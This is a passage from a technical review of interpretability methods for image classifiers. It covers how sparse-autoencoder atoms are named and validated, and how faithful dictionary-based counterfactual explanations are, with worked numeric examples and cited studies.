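The false match arose because, with 24,576 atoms, almost any handful of pictures will activate a few of them. A user who starts from pictures of Brazil will therefore find an atom that seems to represent Brazil, even if none does. Looking up the images in a separate collection that activated the atom most strongly exposed the error.

The images with the most of an atom can also mislead, because they show only the extreme end of its range. An atom whose top images all show fire engines may, at the levels found in ordinary photographs, respond to anything red. The selection should therefore also include images with medium amounts of the atom and similar-looking images without it, such as Machu Picchu in the Brazil example.

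Another option is to fix the meaning of some atoms before training. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains part of the code to predict whether named concepts, such as a beard, are present and where they are. A vision-language model supplies the presence labels and a segmentation model supplies the locations. In three layers of a face classifier, the error when reconstructing from the named concepts was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large on the background as on the face. For a comparison method that learned without locations, the ratio was about 1.

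This suits a user who wants to test a list of suspected cues. It can't reveal cues that nobody thought to name, and finding those is the main reason to learn a dictionary from data. Ding and colleagues leave the rest of the code free to capture such cues, but they interpret that part from the images that activate it most, as before.

### Automatic names

Thousands of atoms are too many to interpret by hand, so software often proposes names. DiDAE's ImageNet experiments used CLIP-Dissect. For each atom, it takes the images in which the atom is active and chooses the word from a fixed list that CLIP matches best to them. If no word on the list fits, the atom still gets the closest one.

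Language models can write freer descriptions, but these can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes an atom in a text model's dictionary that separated Italian examples from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but whose automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

One way to test a description is to ask how well it predicts the atom's activity on new inputs. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted such a test, the autointerpretability score, from text to images:

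1. A captioning model describes every square of a four-by-four grid laid over each image.
2. A language model reads the captions of five images that contain a lot of the atom, along with the atom's amount in each square, and proposes a description.
3. A language model receives this description and the captions of ten other images, five with a lot of the atom and five random ones, and predicts the amount in each square.
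4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true amounts.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and data set, and the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In a control experiment, shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry information about the atoms. But the language model never receives the image, so they acknowledge that a low score may be due to the captions and not the atom.

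### Tests with people and annotations

Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the two tasks to people, using one atom for branches and one for water. Most participants named both atoms correctly but found it harder to predict how active the atom would be in each part of a new image. Their predictions averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model, and the participants disagreed considerably with each other. Six of the 20 test images did not contain the atom. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these, and they had written more detailed descriptions than the others. This suggests that a correct name can be too vague to tell people which images contain the atom.

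Images that were easy for the language model also tended to be easy for people. The correlation was 0.62, but its 95% confidence interval is wide (0.13 to 0.87) because there were only 14 images. The survey covered only two atoms, so it cannot show whether the automatic score would rank the atoms in a whole dictionary as people would.

In other studies, people answer the easier question of whether an atom is interpretable. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students without specialist knowledge looked at pictures for each atom and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". A "yes" means that a viewer saw a pattern, but not that other viewers saw the same one or that it holds for new images.

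Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, avoid a new survey by using existing human annotations. They match atoms to annotated properties, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and then check whether the matched atoms respond when that property changes. For the check, an image generator edits a photograph so that, for example, a solid belly becomes striped. They filtered out failed edits with a classifier and by hand. The score is

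$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the activity of the atoms matched to the added property, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed property. A matched group counts as 1 if any of its atoms is active and 0 otherwise. If the atoms respond correctly, the first average is positive and the second negative.

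DiDAE changes an atom and shows how the image changes. This test does the reverse by changing the image and measuring the effect on the atom, and a good label should pass both tests.

Klotz and colleagues also repeated their measurements on an autoencoder with random weights, whose atoms should have no meaning. TAPAScore fell to almost zero, but the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate an atom are to each other, hardly changed. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the MonoSemanticity score and their own score. Their evidence is weaker because one of the three types of autoencoder they compared was barely sparse, activating about half of its atoms for every image patch. Still, the random-weights result is reason enough not to accept atoms as meaningful on the MonoSemanticity score alone.

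### Ranking atoms by the flips they cause

Even correct labels don't show which atoms a classifier uses. For the freight-car classifier, the most active atom in CLIP's dictionary is named "trains", which doesn't help tell its two classes apart. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* therefore includes a ranking mode for DiDAE that edits atoms across a whole data set and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes.

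A lasso regression first selects the candidates. With all atoms scaled to length 1, $a_i = P^\top(v_i - b)$ contains the inner product of every atom with the centred representation of image $i$. The target $y_i$ is the same difference between the classifier's two outputs as in DiDAE's ordinary stand-in. The regression solves

$$\min_{\beta,\,\beta_0} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\beta^\top a_i + \beta_0 - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1, \qquad w = P\beta$$

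and keeps the atoms with non-zero entries in $\beta$. The vector $w$ gives the weights of the linear stand-in for the classifier. For each image and each candidate, DiDAE then moves the atom's coefficient to its limit in the validation data and applies three tests:

- A latent flip means that the edited representation crosses the stand-in's boundary. Only these edits go on to the decoder.
- An ambient flip means that the real classifier changes its prediction for the decoded image.
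- A verified flip also requires that, after encoding the new image, the intended coefficient has moved in the requested direction.

The number of verified flips determines an atom's rank. The lasso can leave out atoms that would also cause flips. Suppose two atoms have an inner product of 0.9, and $\beta$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Editing the second atom still changes the stand-in's score by 0.9 per unit, but the second atom never becomes a candidate. A user should look up the close neighbours of every atom on the list before treating the list as complete.

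Bender, Kunz and colleagues checked the ranking on a classifier with a known shortcut. The task was to tell fireboats, which often spray jets of water, from lifeboats. A classifier trained on all the images was at least 99.6% accurate, so there was nothing to repair. They therefore used the dictionary's water-jet atom to filter the training images, keeping fireboats only if the atom was active and lifeboats only if it was inactive.

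The water jet ranked first, with 444 latent flips, of which 109 also flipped the real classifier and 92 passed the final test. An atom named "hertfordshire" had the second-highest number of latent flips, 309, but only 4 were verified. Counting only latent flips would have made this atom look like a major influence on the classifier.

The last test is lenient because any movement in the right direction counts, however small, even if other coefficients move too. If redrawing an image moved the coefficient up or down at random, about half of the ambient flips would pass. For the water jet, 84% passed, which is well above chance. The experiment also favours the method, because the filtering made the shortcut coincide with one atom of the dictionary. A real shortcut may be spread over several atoms or missing from the dictionary.

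After further training on counterfactuals for the atoms judged to be misleading, average accuracy over the four combinations of class and water jet rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. As intended, the gain was larger for images without a jet (from 93.4% to 98.1%) than for images with one (from 98.8% to 99.3%).

### The atom named "tracks"

The freight-car classifier is the more realistic case because Bender, Kunz and colleagues planted nothing in its training data. Only four atoms had verified flips. "Bin" came first, followed by "tracks" with 40 verified flips and then "graffiti", which earlier research had identified as a misleading cue for freight cars. The before-and-after images showed that "bin" and "travelling" change the body of the car, so both are legitimate evidence for the class despite their names.

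The name "tracks" was misleading in a different way. The atom's edits tend to show a view along the line, often without a car, and the classifier labelled such empty scenes as freight cars. An engineer relying on the automatic name might collect photographs of passenger cars standing on rails, which could miss the problem. The edited images suggest collecting photographs of passenger cars taken along the line instead. The error may also be less serious than it looks, because the classifier has only two possible answers and must give one of them even to an empty track. It matters only if such pictures will occur in use.

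Real photographs that contain a lot of the atom would help show whether the empty view comes from the atom or the decoder. If they also show empty lines seen from the middle of the track, the new name is probably right.

The repair's gain of 0.8 points in average group accuracy is weak evidence that the shortcut was important. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars with tracks and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting that one freight car alone would raise the average over the four groups by 0.9 points, more than the entire gain.

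The labels also depended on one person, the first author, who viewed before-and-after pairs for each atom, and the published examples were chosen by hand. Bender, Kunz and colleagues say that several atoms pass the flip test but have labels too noisy to act on.

A user without a decoder can still test an atom by editing it. Stevens and colleagues change its coefficient, add the residual back and pass the edited representation to the rest of the model. In a model that labels the regions of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without changing the other regions. This method avoids decoder errors and the artefacts that SCALE's single-atom edits often produced, but it requires a model that works directly on the edited representation.

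### Why the atoms may not be single concepts

Some atoms have no good name because the learning method could not separate the concepts involved. With principal components or singular vectors, variance can determine a plane without determining the axes inside it. Suppose a square's horizontal and vertical positions vary equally and independently. Every pair of perpendicular directions in that plane then captures the same variance, so two diagonals fit the data as well as the original axes do. This is why the singular vectors for the Square images mixed the two positions, and why editing one of these vectors moves the square diagonally.

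A sparsity penalty can distinguish the true axes from the diagonals if the concepts are usually absent. An input that contains one unit of a single concept has the code $(1, 0)$ on the true axes and about $(0.71, 0.71)$ on the diagonals, which raises the L1 norm from 1 to 1.41. The penalty helps much less with a property like position, which every image has.

Sparse dictionaries can fail in other ways. Klotz and colleagues describe three known problems:

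- **Merging:** concepts that usually occur together share an atom, as with the wolf and the snow, and a reader may credit the wrong one.
- **Splitting:** one concept is spread over several atoms. "Striped belly" might become one atom for stripes and another for the belly region. Editing only one of them can then understate how much the concept matters.
- **Absorption:** a general atom stays inactive in cases that a more specialised atom covers. A "dog" atom might be zero for poodles because a "poodle" atom already includes what makes them dogs. Removing "dog" from a picture of a poodle would then change nothing, and a user might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores dogs.

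Larger dictionaries can increase splitting. Klotz and colleagues compared dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 atoms, allowing up to three atoms per annotated property. For Top-K autoencoders on bird photographs, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 atoms, but the response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. They recommend moderate sizes, although the effect depends on the type of autoencoder. JumpReLU autoencoders showed no such sharp fall on the bird photographs.

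### Different runs, different atoms

The atoms can also change between training runs that use the same data and settings. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained autoencoders four times with different random seeds and paired the atoms of two runs to maximise the average cosine similarity. For a Top-K autoencoder on DINOv2, this average was only 0.54. The second most important atom for recognising rabbits in one run had no close counterpart in another, where the best match had a similarity of 0.58. The researchers say that roughly half the concepts survive a new run, but an average of 0.54 could also mean that nearly every atom has a mediocre match.

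Their remedy is to build the atoms out of real data. They group the training representations into 32,000 clusters and write each atom as

$$p_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\, c_i + e_j, \qquad W_{ji} \ge 0, \quad \sum_i W_{ji} = 1$$

where $c_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$. Without the correction $e_j$, every atom is a weighted average of cluster centres and so lies in the convex hull of the data. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, allows a correction of limited length, which improves reconstruction. The table compares it on DINOv2 with a Top-K autoencoder and with convex non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), using 2,000 atoms each.

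| Measure | Top-K | RA-SAE | Convex NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% | 55.5% |
| Similarity between runs | 0.542 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Distance of atoms from real data | 0.551 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
| Highest similarity between two atoms of one run | 0.728 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.89 | 6.65 |

RA-SAE is as stable as the older method and reconstructs the representations almost as well as Top-K. The last two rows give reason for some caution. Stable rank measures how evenly the atoms spread over different directions. A value of 5.89 means that a single direction accounts for about a sixth of the atoms' total squared length, compared with less than a hundredth for Top-K. When atoms are this similar, it is easier to find a close match for each one in another run, whatever they mean.

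The starting point may also contribute to the stability. In the code that Fel and colleagues print, each atom starts at the cluster centre with the same index, so runs that share the centres begin with the same dictionary. Ordinary autoencoders usually start from random atoms. Starting a Top-K autoencoder from the same centres would show how much of the stability comes from the constraint.

A test with known answers gives a better reason to try the method. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects from sets of 9 to 20, trained a dictionary with one atom per object, and checked how well a single atom could indicate whether an object was present. On DINOv2, RA-SAE was right 94% of the time and Top-K 81%. For a set of 20 equally common objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the Top-K result is poor. But real dictionaries have thousands of atoms, and the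 number of concepts is unknown, so RA-SAE's advantage may be smaller in practice.

Fel and colleagues keep the atoms inside the convex hull of the data, while Artelt and Hammer's lemma keeps the counterfactual inside the convex hull of the atoms. An archetypal dictionary therefore doesn't make every edit plausible.

### Accepting, renaming or rejecting an atom

No single score settles whether an atom is fit to appear in an explanation. The following order puts the checks that need the least human effort first:

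1. Train the dictionary again with at least two other seeds and find the closest match for each atom that will appear in an explanation. Compare its similarity with that of the next-best match. An atom without a clear counterpart should not get a name yet.
2. View images with high, medium and zero amounts of the atom, including some that look similar but don't contain it. Write a description specific enough to exclude those, and only then look at the automatic name.
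3. Give the description to someone who hasn't seen the images, and ask them to predict which new images contain the atom.
4. Edit the atom in randomly chosen inputs and look at all the results, including those that did not flip. Encode the new images and list which other coefficients moved.
5. If possible, change the described property in some real images and check that the atom's coefficient follows.

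An atom can be accepted if the description predicts where it is active and the edits change that property and little else. If the results agree with each other but indicate a different property, as they did for "tracks", the atom should be renamed and the third step repeated with the new description. If the edits consistently change two things together, the name should include both ("wolf in snow"). If several atoms are parts of one concept, they should be edited as a group and given one name.

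An atom should stay unnamed if nobody can write a description that predicts new images, or if its edits change different things in different inputs. Such an atom may still influence the classifier. If its edits reliably flip predictions, the explanation should show the before-and-after images without a name.

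## Testing whether a plausible explanation is true to the model

An explanation may leave out most of what the classifier responds to, even if its atom is accurately named and flips the prediction in realistic images. A dictionary keeps counterfactuals plausible by excluding every change its atoms cannot produce. If the classifier responds strongly to an excluded change, no explanation built from the atoms can include it.

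### What the atoms hide

For a two-class linear classifier, the search over codes looks for a small $\delta$ with $a^\top \delta \ge t$, where $a = P^\top w$ and $t$ is how far the rebuilt input's score falls short. The weights $w$ affect $a$ and $t$ only through their products with the atoms and the base. A second classifier with weights $w + u$ therefore has the same $a$ and $t$ if $u$ is orthogonal to every atom and to the base ($P^\top u = 0$ and $b^\top u = 0$). Both classifiers then get the same explanation for every input, however large $u$ is. If $u$ is orthogonal to the atoms but not to the base, lowering the constant $w_0$ by $b^\top u$ cancels the difference. Limits on the code or on the density don't separate the two classifiers, because those limits don't depend on the classifier.

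Artelt and Hammer used 10 atoms for digit images of 64 pixels. A linear classifier's weights could therefore change by any amount in at least 54 independent directions without altering any explanation, as long as the constant term is adjusted to cancel the effect on the base.

In the worked search example, where adding 0.5 of $p_2$ flips the prediction, the weights are $-p_1 + 2p_2 + 2q$ with $q = (0, 0, 0.8, -0.6)$. The direction $q$ has length 1 and lies outside the span. Raising its weight from 2 to 20 gives the second row of this table:

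| Weight on $q$ | All weights | Score of the input | Nearest change in pixels | Dictionary's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−0.6, −0.8, 2.8, 0.4) | −1 | 0.333 | Add 0.5 of $p_2$ |
| 20 | (−0.6, −0.8, 17.2, −10.4) | −1 | 0.050 | Add 0.5 of $p_2$ |

The input contains nothing along $q$, so its score stays at −1. The nearest change in pixels has length $1/\lVert w \rVert$, which falls from 1/3 to $1/\sqrt{405}$. Suppose a new scanner makes the third entry 0.04 brighter and the fourth 0.03 darker, a step of 0.05 along $q$. This raises the first classifier's score by only 0.1, but it raises the second's by 1, to the boundary. A user who relies on the dictionary would have no reason to expect this difference.

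Keeping the residual exposes part of the problem. The input $(1.2, 1.6, 0.06, 0.58)$ has the same code as the original input but a residual of $-0.3q$. If the search keeps this residual, it has to add 0.8 of $p_2$ for the first classifier and 3.5 for the second. The second amount is large enough that it should make a user suspicious, but the explanation still names $p_2$ and doesn't mention $q$.

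A more direct check is to compute the share of $w$'s squared length that lies in the span. This share is 56% for the first classifier and 1.2% for the second. For weights that point in a random direction, the expected share is the number of independent atoms divided by the number of pixels, which is 50% in the example and 16% for the digits. A share far below that means the classifier is mostly sensitive to changes the dictionary cannot express. For a neural network, the gradient at the input can replace $w$, though it describes the network's behavior only near that input.

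Dictionaries learned from representations often have more atoms than dimensions, so they usually span the whole representation space. The encoder, however, discards some of the information in an image. If it gives two images the same representation, no edit to that representation can explain why a pixel classifier gives them different outputs. This limits DiDAE when it explains a separate pixel classifier through CLIP, even with a perfect dictionary.

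### Does behaviour away from the data matter?

Someone with a real loan application or a real tissue sample may reasonably not care how the model treats inputs that never occur. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, build their method on a similar view. They object that the usual search treats a counterfactual as a point near the original with no connection to the data, so it can return points where real data have almost zero probability. In their model, the original $x$ and the counterfactual $x'$ both come from the data distribution and are correlated with each other:

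$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ x' \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{pmatrix} \mu \\ \mu \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \alpha\Sigma \\ \alpha\Sigma & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the data. If $\alpha$ is 1, the two points are identical, and if it is 0, they are independent draws.

For a linear classifier, this model moves the counterfactual in the direction $\Sigma w$ to reach the requested score, so the counterfactual changes little in directions where the data vary little. Suppose the data in the worked example have variance 1 along each atom and 0.0001 along $q$. Even with a weight of 20 on $q$, the changes along $p_1$, $p_2$ and $q$ are in the ratio $-1 : 2 : 0.002$. A small dictionary goes further and treats the variance outside its span as zero.

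The opposing view is that an explanation which hides a model's odd behaviour makes the model look better than it is. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue that methods which learn plausibility from a separate model shift the task of producing realistic explanations from the classifier to that model. They trained a simple network on MNIST to over 90% accuracy and used three methods to turn an image of a nine into a seven. One result was nearly identical to the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and one was a fairly convincing seven. The classifier labelled all three as sevens with high confidence, so its predictions could not show which image best reflected what it had learned.

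They call a counterfactual faithful if it is likely under the distribution that the classifier itself has learned for the requested class. (They reserve "fidelity" for agreement with the classifier's prediction, which every valid counterfactual has.) To draw samples from this distribution, they start from random inputs and repeat the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \nabla E(x_j) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

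where $E$ is minus the classifier's score for the requested class before the softmax, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $r_j$ is random noise. Each step raises the score on average, while the noise keeps the samples varied. Unfaithfulness is the average distance between the counterfactual and these samples, and implausibility is its average distance from real examples of the requested class.

This measure can detect the difference that the dictionary missed. If every entry must lie between 0 and 2, the samples for a linear classifier have independent entries with densities proportional to $e^{w_i x_i}$. Their third and fourth entries average $(1.65, 1.13)$ when the weight on $q$ is 2 and $(1.94, 0.10)$ when it is 20. In those two entries, the dictionary's counterfactual $(1.2, 1.6, 0.6, 0.8)$ is 1.1 away from the first average and 1.5 from the second. Its first two entries are equally far from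 the averages for both classifiers, so it explains the classifier with a weight of 20 less faithfully.

Altmeyer and colleagues also propose a search method, ECCCo, which minimises the usual prediction loss and distance, plus the energy $E$ and a penalty for uncertain predictions. The penalty comes from conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-out data to find which labels remain plausible for an input given the model's output. The variant ECCCo+ searches over coordinates along the first few principal components instead of the raw features.

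They tested the methods on eight data sets. The clearest results come from data on Californian house prices, for which they trained a group of ordinary networks and a second group that also learned to generate realistic data. REVISE uses a separate generative model to make its explanations plausible.

| Method | Unfaithfulness, ordinary networks | Implausibility, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness, generative networks | Implausibility, generative networks |
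|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

REVISE's counterfactuals are almost equally plausible for both groups, so a user could not tell from their realism which networks had learned the data well. ECCCo's implausibility falls from 1.94 to 0.69. This difference between the methods is the best evidence for the argument that plausibility should come from the classifier. With the generative networks, however, REVISE is about as faithful as ECCCo, so a separate model does little harm when the classifier has learned realistic features.

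The evidence for images is much weaker. On MNIST, unfaithfulness ranges only from 0.243 to 0.250 across five methods and two networks. This is probably because samples from an ordinary image classifier look like noise, and every digit is about equally far from noise. ECCCo has the lowest unfaithfulness for the simpler network but the highest implausibility for both networks. The comparison also favours ECCCo, because the energy it minimises defines the samples used to score it.

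ECCCo+ is in effect a search over codes with principal components as atoms. For the simpler MNIST network, it lost most of ECCCo's small advantage in faithfulness, scoring 0.246 against 0.243 for ECCCo and 0.247 for the unconstrained search (lower is more faithful), but it reduced implausibility from 0.420 to 0.306. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that faithfulness suffered because such networks are sensitive to variation that the first components leave out. The direction $q$ has the same effect in the worked example.

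*Looking in the mirror* (2025) adopts their definition of faithfulness but interprets it differently. It argues that a classifier learns features and the boundaries between classes, so a faithful counterfactual should correspond to both. Its method, Mirror-CFE, therefore uses the classifier's own encoder and moves the representation straight towards the class boundary. Unlike a small dictionary, it uses all of the final layer's weights. But it cannot show which of many simultaneous changes mattered, and it still needs a separately trained generator to turn the result into an image.

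Ignoring how a classifier behaves away from the data is justified only if future inputs resemble the training data. People who deploy classifiers can rarely guarantee this, because scanners and cameras change and some users try to fool the model. An explanation for an audit should therefore show the atom edit next to the nearest unconstrained change, even if that change is unreadable. If the unconstrained change is many times smaller, the explanation should include a note that the classifier also responds to something outside the dictionary. For a single decision about ordinary data, it may be enough to compare the classifier's scores on held-out inputs with its scores on their rebuilt versions. If the scores barely differ, what the dictionary leaves out has little influence on real cases.

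### Errors from the encoding, the stand-in and the decoder

Even if the dictionary contains everything relevant, the steps around the search can change the score, starting with encoding. In the worked example, the input scores $-1$, but the shrunken code $(1.9, 0.4)$ scores $-1.1$. A search from that code adds 0.55 of $p_2$ and ends at $(1.9, 0.95)$. Compared with the exact code $(2, 0.5)$, however, the counterfactual contains only 0.45 more of $p_2$ and also 0.1 less of $p_1$, so the reported edit overstates the increase in $p_2$ and omits the decrease in $p_1$.

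An edit of size zero isolates this error. The user runs the whole procedure without changing the code and classifies the result, $x_0'$. The total change in the score then splits into two parts:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \underbrace{f(x_0') - f(x)}_{\text{procedure}} + \underbrace{f(x') - f(x_0')}_{\text{edit}}$$

In the example, the procedure contributes $-0.1$ and the edit contributes $1.1$. Repeating the test on a few hundred held-out inputs shows how often the procedure alone flips a prediction. An explanation method's 30% flip rate is far less impressive if the procedure flips 20% of predictions with a zero edit.

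Goldwasser and Hooker's method can return a counterfactual without making any edit. It encodes an image, then changes the code until the classifier's score for the decoded image reaches the target. If the reconstruction from the unedited code already meets the target, the search stops before its first step and returns that reconstruction as the counterfactual, so an explanation would describe an edit that never took place.

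DiDAE's edit-friendly inversion passes the zero-edit test automatically, because it records exactly the noise needed to reproduce the original image. A perfect result therefore provides no evidence about what the decoder does once the representation changes. The zero edit is a real test with the lossy DDIM inversion, which can fail to reproduce the image.

The second source of error is the linear stand-in that DiDAE uses to choose the direction of an edit. A stand-in can match the classifier on every real image and still be wrong about edits. Suppose the classifier's score is $2z_2$, and the amounts of the first two atoms, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are equal in every real image. The formula $z_1 + z_2$ then matches the classifier's score on all of these images, and a regression that penalizes large weights will produce it. Adding one unit of the first atom raises the stand-in's score by 1 but leaves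 the classifier's score unchanged.

Only reclassification by the real model can reveal this. It helps to record the change in score as well as the flips, and to plot it against the change that the stand-in predicted for the same edits. Points scattered around a line with a slope near 1 support the stand-in. A flat cloud means that the stand-in approximates the classifier poorly or that the decoder did not preserve the edit, and re-encoding can help to tell which.

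A classifier that is a linear layer on the same encoder doesn't need a stand-in. In single runs on CelebA-Blond, the Gain (the share of missing accuracy that training on the counterfactuals recovers) was more than twice as high for such a classifier as for a separate network. Bender, Kunz and colleagues attribute the difference to the linear classifier using the same representation that DiDAE edits. A single linear layer may also be easier to correct than a whole network, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

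The third source is the decoder, which may add unrequested changes. Re-encoding the finished image shows which coefficients moved. Suppose we request 0.5 more of $p_2$, but re-encoding finds only 0.3 more of $p_2$ and 0.4 less of $p_1$. The score still rises by 1, but 0.4 of that rise comes from $p_1$. DiDAE's test for verified flips would accept this edit because it checks only whether $p_2$ moved in the requested direction. Multiplying the change in each coefficient by that atom's effect on the score, as in this example, shows how much of the flip the named atom explains.

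Re-encoding cannot detect anything that the encoder ignores. It is also a weaker test if the decoder learned to pass it. Mirror-CFE, for example, trains its generator so that re-encoding an image returns the intended representation. A second encoder, trained separately, gives more independent evidence. Where labelled attributes exist, the scores that Goldwasser and Hooker use to describe their counterfactuals are also useful. They train a predictor $g_a$ for each attribute $a$, such as glasses or lipstick, and report

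$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(x') - g_a(x)}{\text{range of } a}$$

For an edit meant to change only hair colour, every other $\phi_a$ should be close to zero. Predictors that take the image as input are preferable here. Goldwasser and Hooker also offer a version that needs less compute and takes the generator's code as input, but it can miss changes that the code does not represent.

A decoder can even learn to fool the classifier. *Looking in the mirror* reports that this happened when the generator's training penalised pixel differences between the source image and the counterfactual, while also rewarding images that received the requested prediction. The generator learned to get that prediction by adding noise too faint to see. The researchers replaced the pixel penalty with one that ties distances between images to distances between their representations.

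### Comparing with an unrelated edit of equal size

A zero edit cannot show whether any sufficiently large edit would flip the prediction. For that, the user needs to edit atoms that have nothing to do with the explanation, the control that was missing from SCALE's evaluation. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose perhaps 20 atoms at random, leaving out those that the explanation names and their close neighbours.
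2. In each image, change each of these atoms so that the representation moves as far as it did under the original edit.
3. Decode with the same settings and the same recorded noise, then run the real classifier.
4. Compare the flip rates on the same images.

It is safer to choose the control atoms at random, because choosing only atoms that have little effect on the stand-in's output would bring the stand-in's errors into the control. Some atoms have such a narrow range in real data that a step of equal length would produce an unnatural image. The user should replace those atoms, because the classifier might react to the unnaturalness. Steps of equal length can also change the image by very different amounts, so reporting the visible change for both edits, for instance with LPIPS, shows whether the comparison was fair.

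Suppose editing the named atom flips the model's prediction on 40 of 100 images, and editing a control atom flips it on 25. If 18 images flip under both edits, 22 flip only under the named edit and 7 only under the control. If the two edits were equally likely to cause a flip, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The named atom therefore has an effect of its own, but that effect explains far fewer than 40 flips.

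This control is unnecessary for a linear classifier on a pixel dictionary, because $a_j$ gives the exact effect of every atom. It matters most for deep networks with a decoder, where the effect of an edit is hard to predict.

### Why flip rates can reward the wrong edit

Most comparisons between methods rely on how often the counterfactuals flip a prediction. Bender, Kunz and colleagues use a stricter count, which requires each flip to work on a second classifier too, but they point out that it still accepts a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data. They think this is how SCE achieved a very high flip rate on faces despite its painted masks and textures.

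Their other quality scores, for diversity, conciseness and whether the main cue changed, don't solve the problem because they all rely on another neural network, which the same pattern could fool too. On faces, that network was also trained on the same annotations as DiDAE's dictionary, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their method on all three scores.

Each score also covers a different set of images. Conciseness counts only the attempts that flipped the prediction, and diversity counts only the images for which both attempts flipped it. A method that flips one easy image with a very small edit and fails on all the others would therefore get an excellent conciseness score. Replacing every image with a typical example of the requested class would give a perfect flip rate without explaining anything about the original image.

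Like the adversarial noise discussed at the start, a transferable pattern may still have high fidelity if the classifiers rely on it. It fails as an explanation because a person cannot recognise or describe it, which the flip rate does not measure.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore give most weight to Gain, whose final measurement uses real images that no explainer has seen. They argue that a meaningless edit can't raise Gain because the classifier learns nothing useful from it. This argument is plausible but too strong. The teacher would return the edited image to the training set with its original label, so the classifier would learn to ignore the pattern the edit introduced. This could help on real images if that pattern overlaps with the misleading cue.

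Flip rate and Gain sometimes disagree sharply in the results of Bender, Kunz and colleagues. On Square, the gradient method DiME had a flip rate of only 8.0% but a Gain of 69.1. On Camelyon17, its flip rate was 49.5% and its Gain was $-3.9$ in the single run they made. The Square result may mean that a few good images are enough to repair a classifier on an easy task, which they mention as a weakness of Gain. They also call Gain coarse and dependent on the teacher.

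Computing Gain requires a classifier with room for improvement and a test set with labels for the misleading cue. Researchers can use it to compare methods on a benchmark, but not to verify a single explanation, and someone with a new classifier whose flaw is unknown can't compute it. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which shares an author with DiDAE, the repair procedure behind Gain was the most consistently effective of those compared, even with little data. The study also found that some combinations of class and cue were often too rare in the validation data to choose between models reliably.

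### Do plausible counterfactuals help people?

The Alien Zoo study, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, is the most direct comparison of closest and plausible counterfactuals. In November 2021, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to work out how to feed a pack of aliens with five kinds of plants. The participants made twelve feeding decisions, and after every second one they saw which choices would have led to better results. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only counterfactuals that were real examples from the training data.

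Under the hidden rule, the pack grew with the amount of plant 2, but only if either the amount of plant 4 was 1 or 2, or the amount of plant 5 was at least 4. A decision tree learned this rule from 10,922 examples. The researchers had removed some of the data so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ.

The group with the closest counterfactuals learned more. Kuhl and her co-authors had expected the plausible ones to help more, because seeing typical examples should give people a better picture of the data. The survey showed no difference in how useful or understandable people found the explanations. Kuhl and her co-authors suggest that a counterfactual seems plausible to people when it is similar to what actually happened, which is different from high density. Another, simpler reason may be that a real training example is likely to differ from the participant's choice in several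 plants at once, which makes it harder to see which difference mattered.

The result may not apply to images, but it suggests that a plausibility constraint has a drawback if it introduces extra changes. SCALE's prototype edits carry a greater risk of this than single-atom edits because they move a whole code.

Newer studies mostly test whether common quality measures agree with people's judgements. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each person rated 12 of them on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, so about 24 people rated each one. The researchers compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original and the average distance to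 the five nearest training examples.

The correlations were generally weak and differed between the data sets, and combining several measures did not reliably predict the ratings any better. This is good evidence against using such a measure as a substitute for asking people, but weaker evidence that plausibility doesn't matter to them, because with only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more. All the counterfactuals also came from one method that steers towards typical examples of the requested class, so very implausible ones may have been rare.

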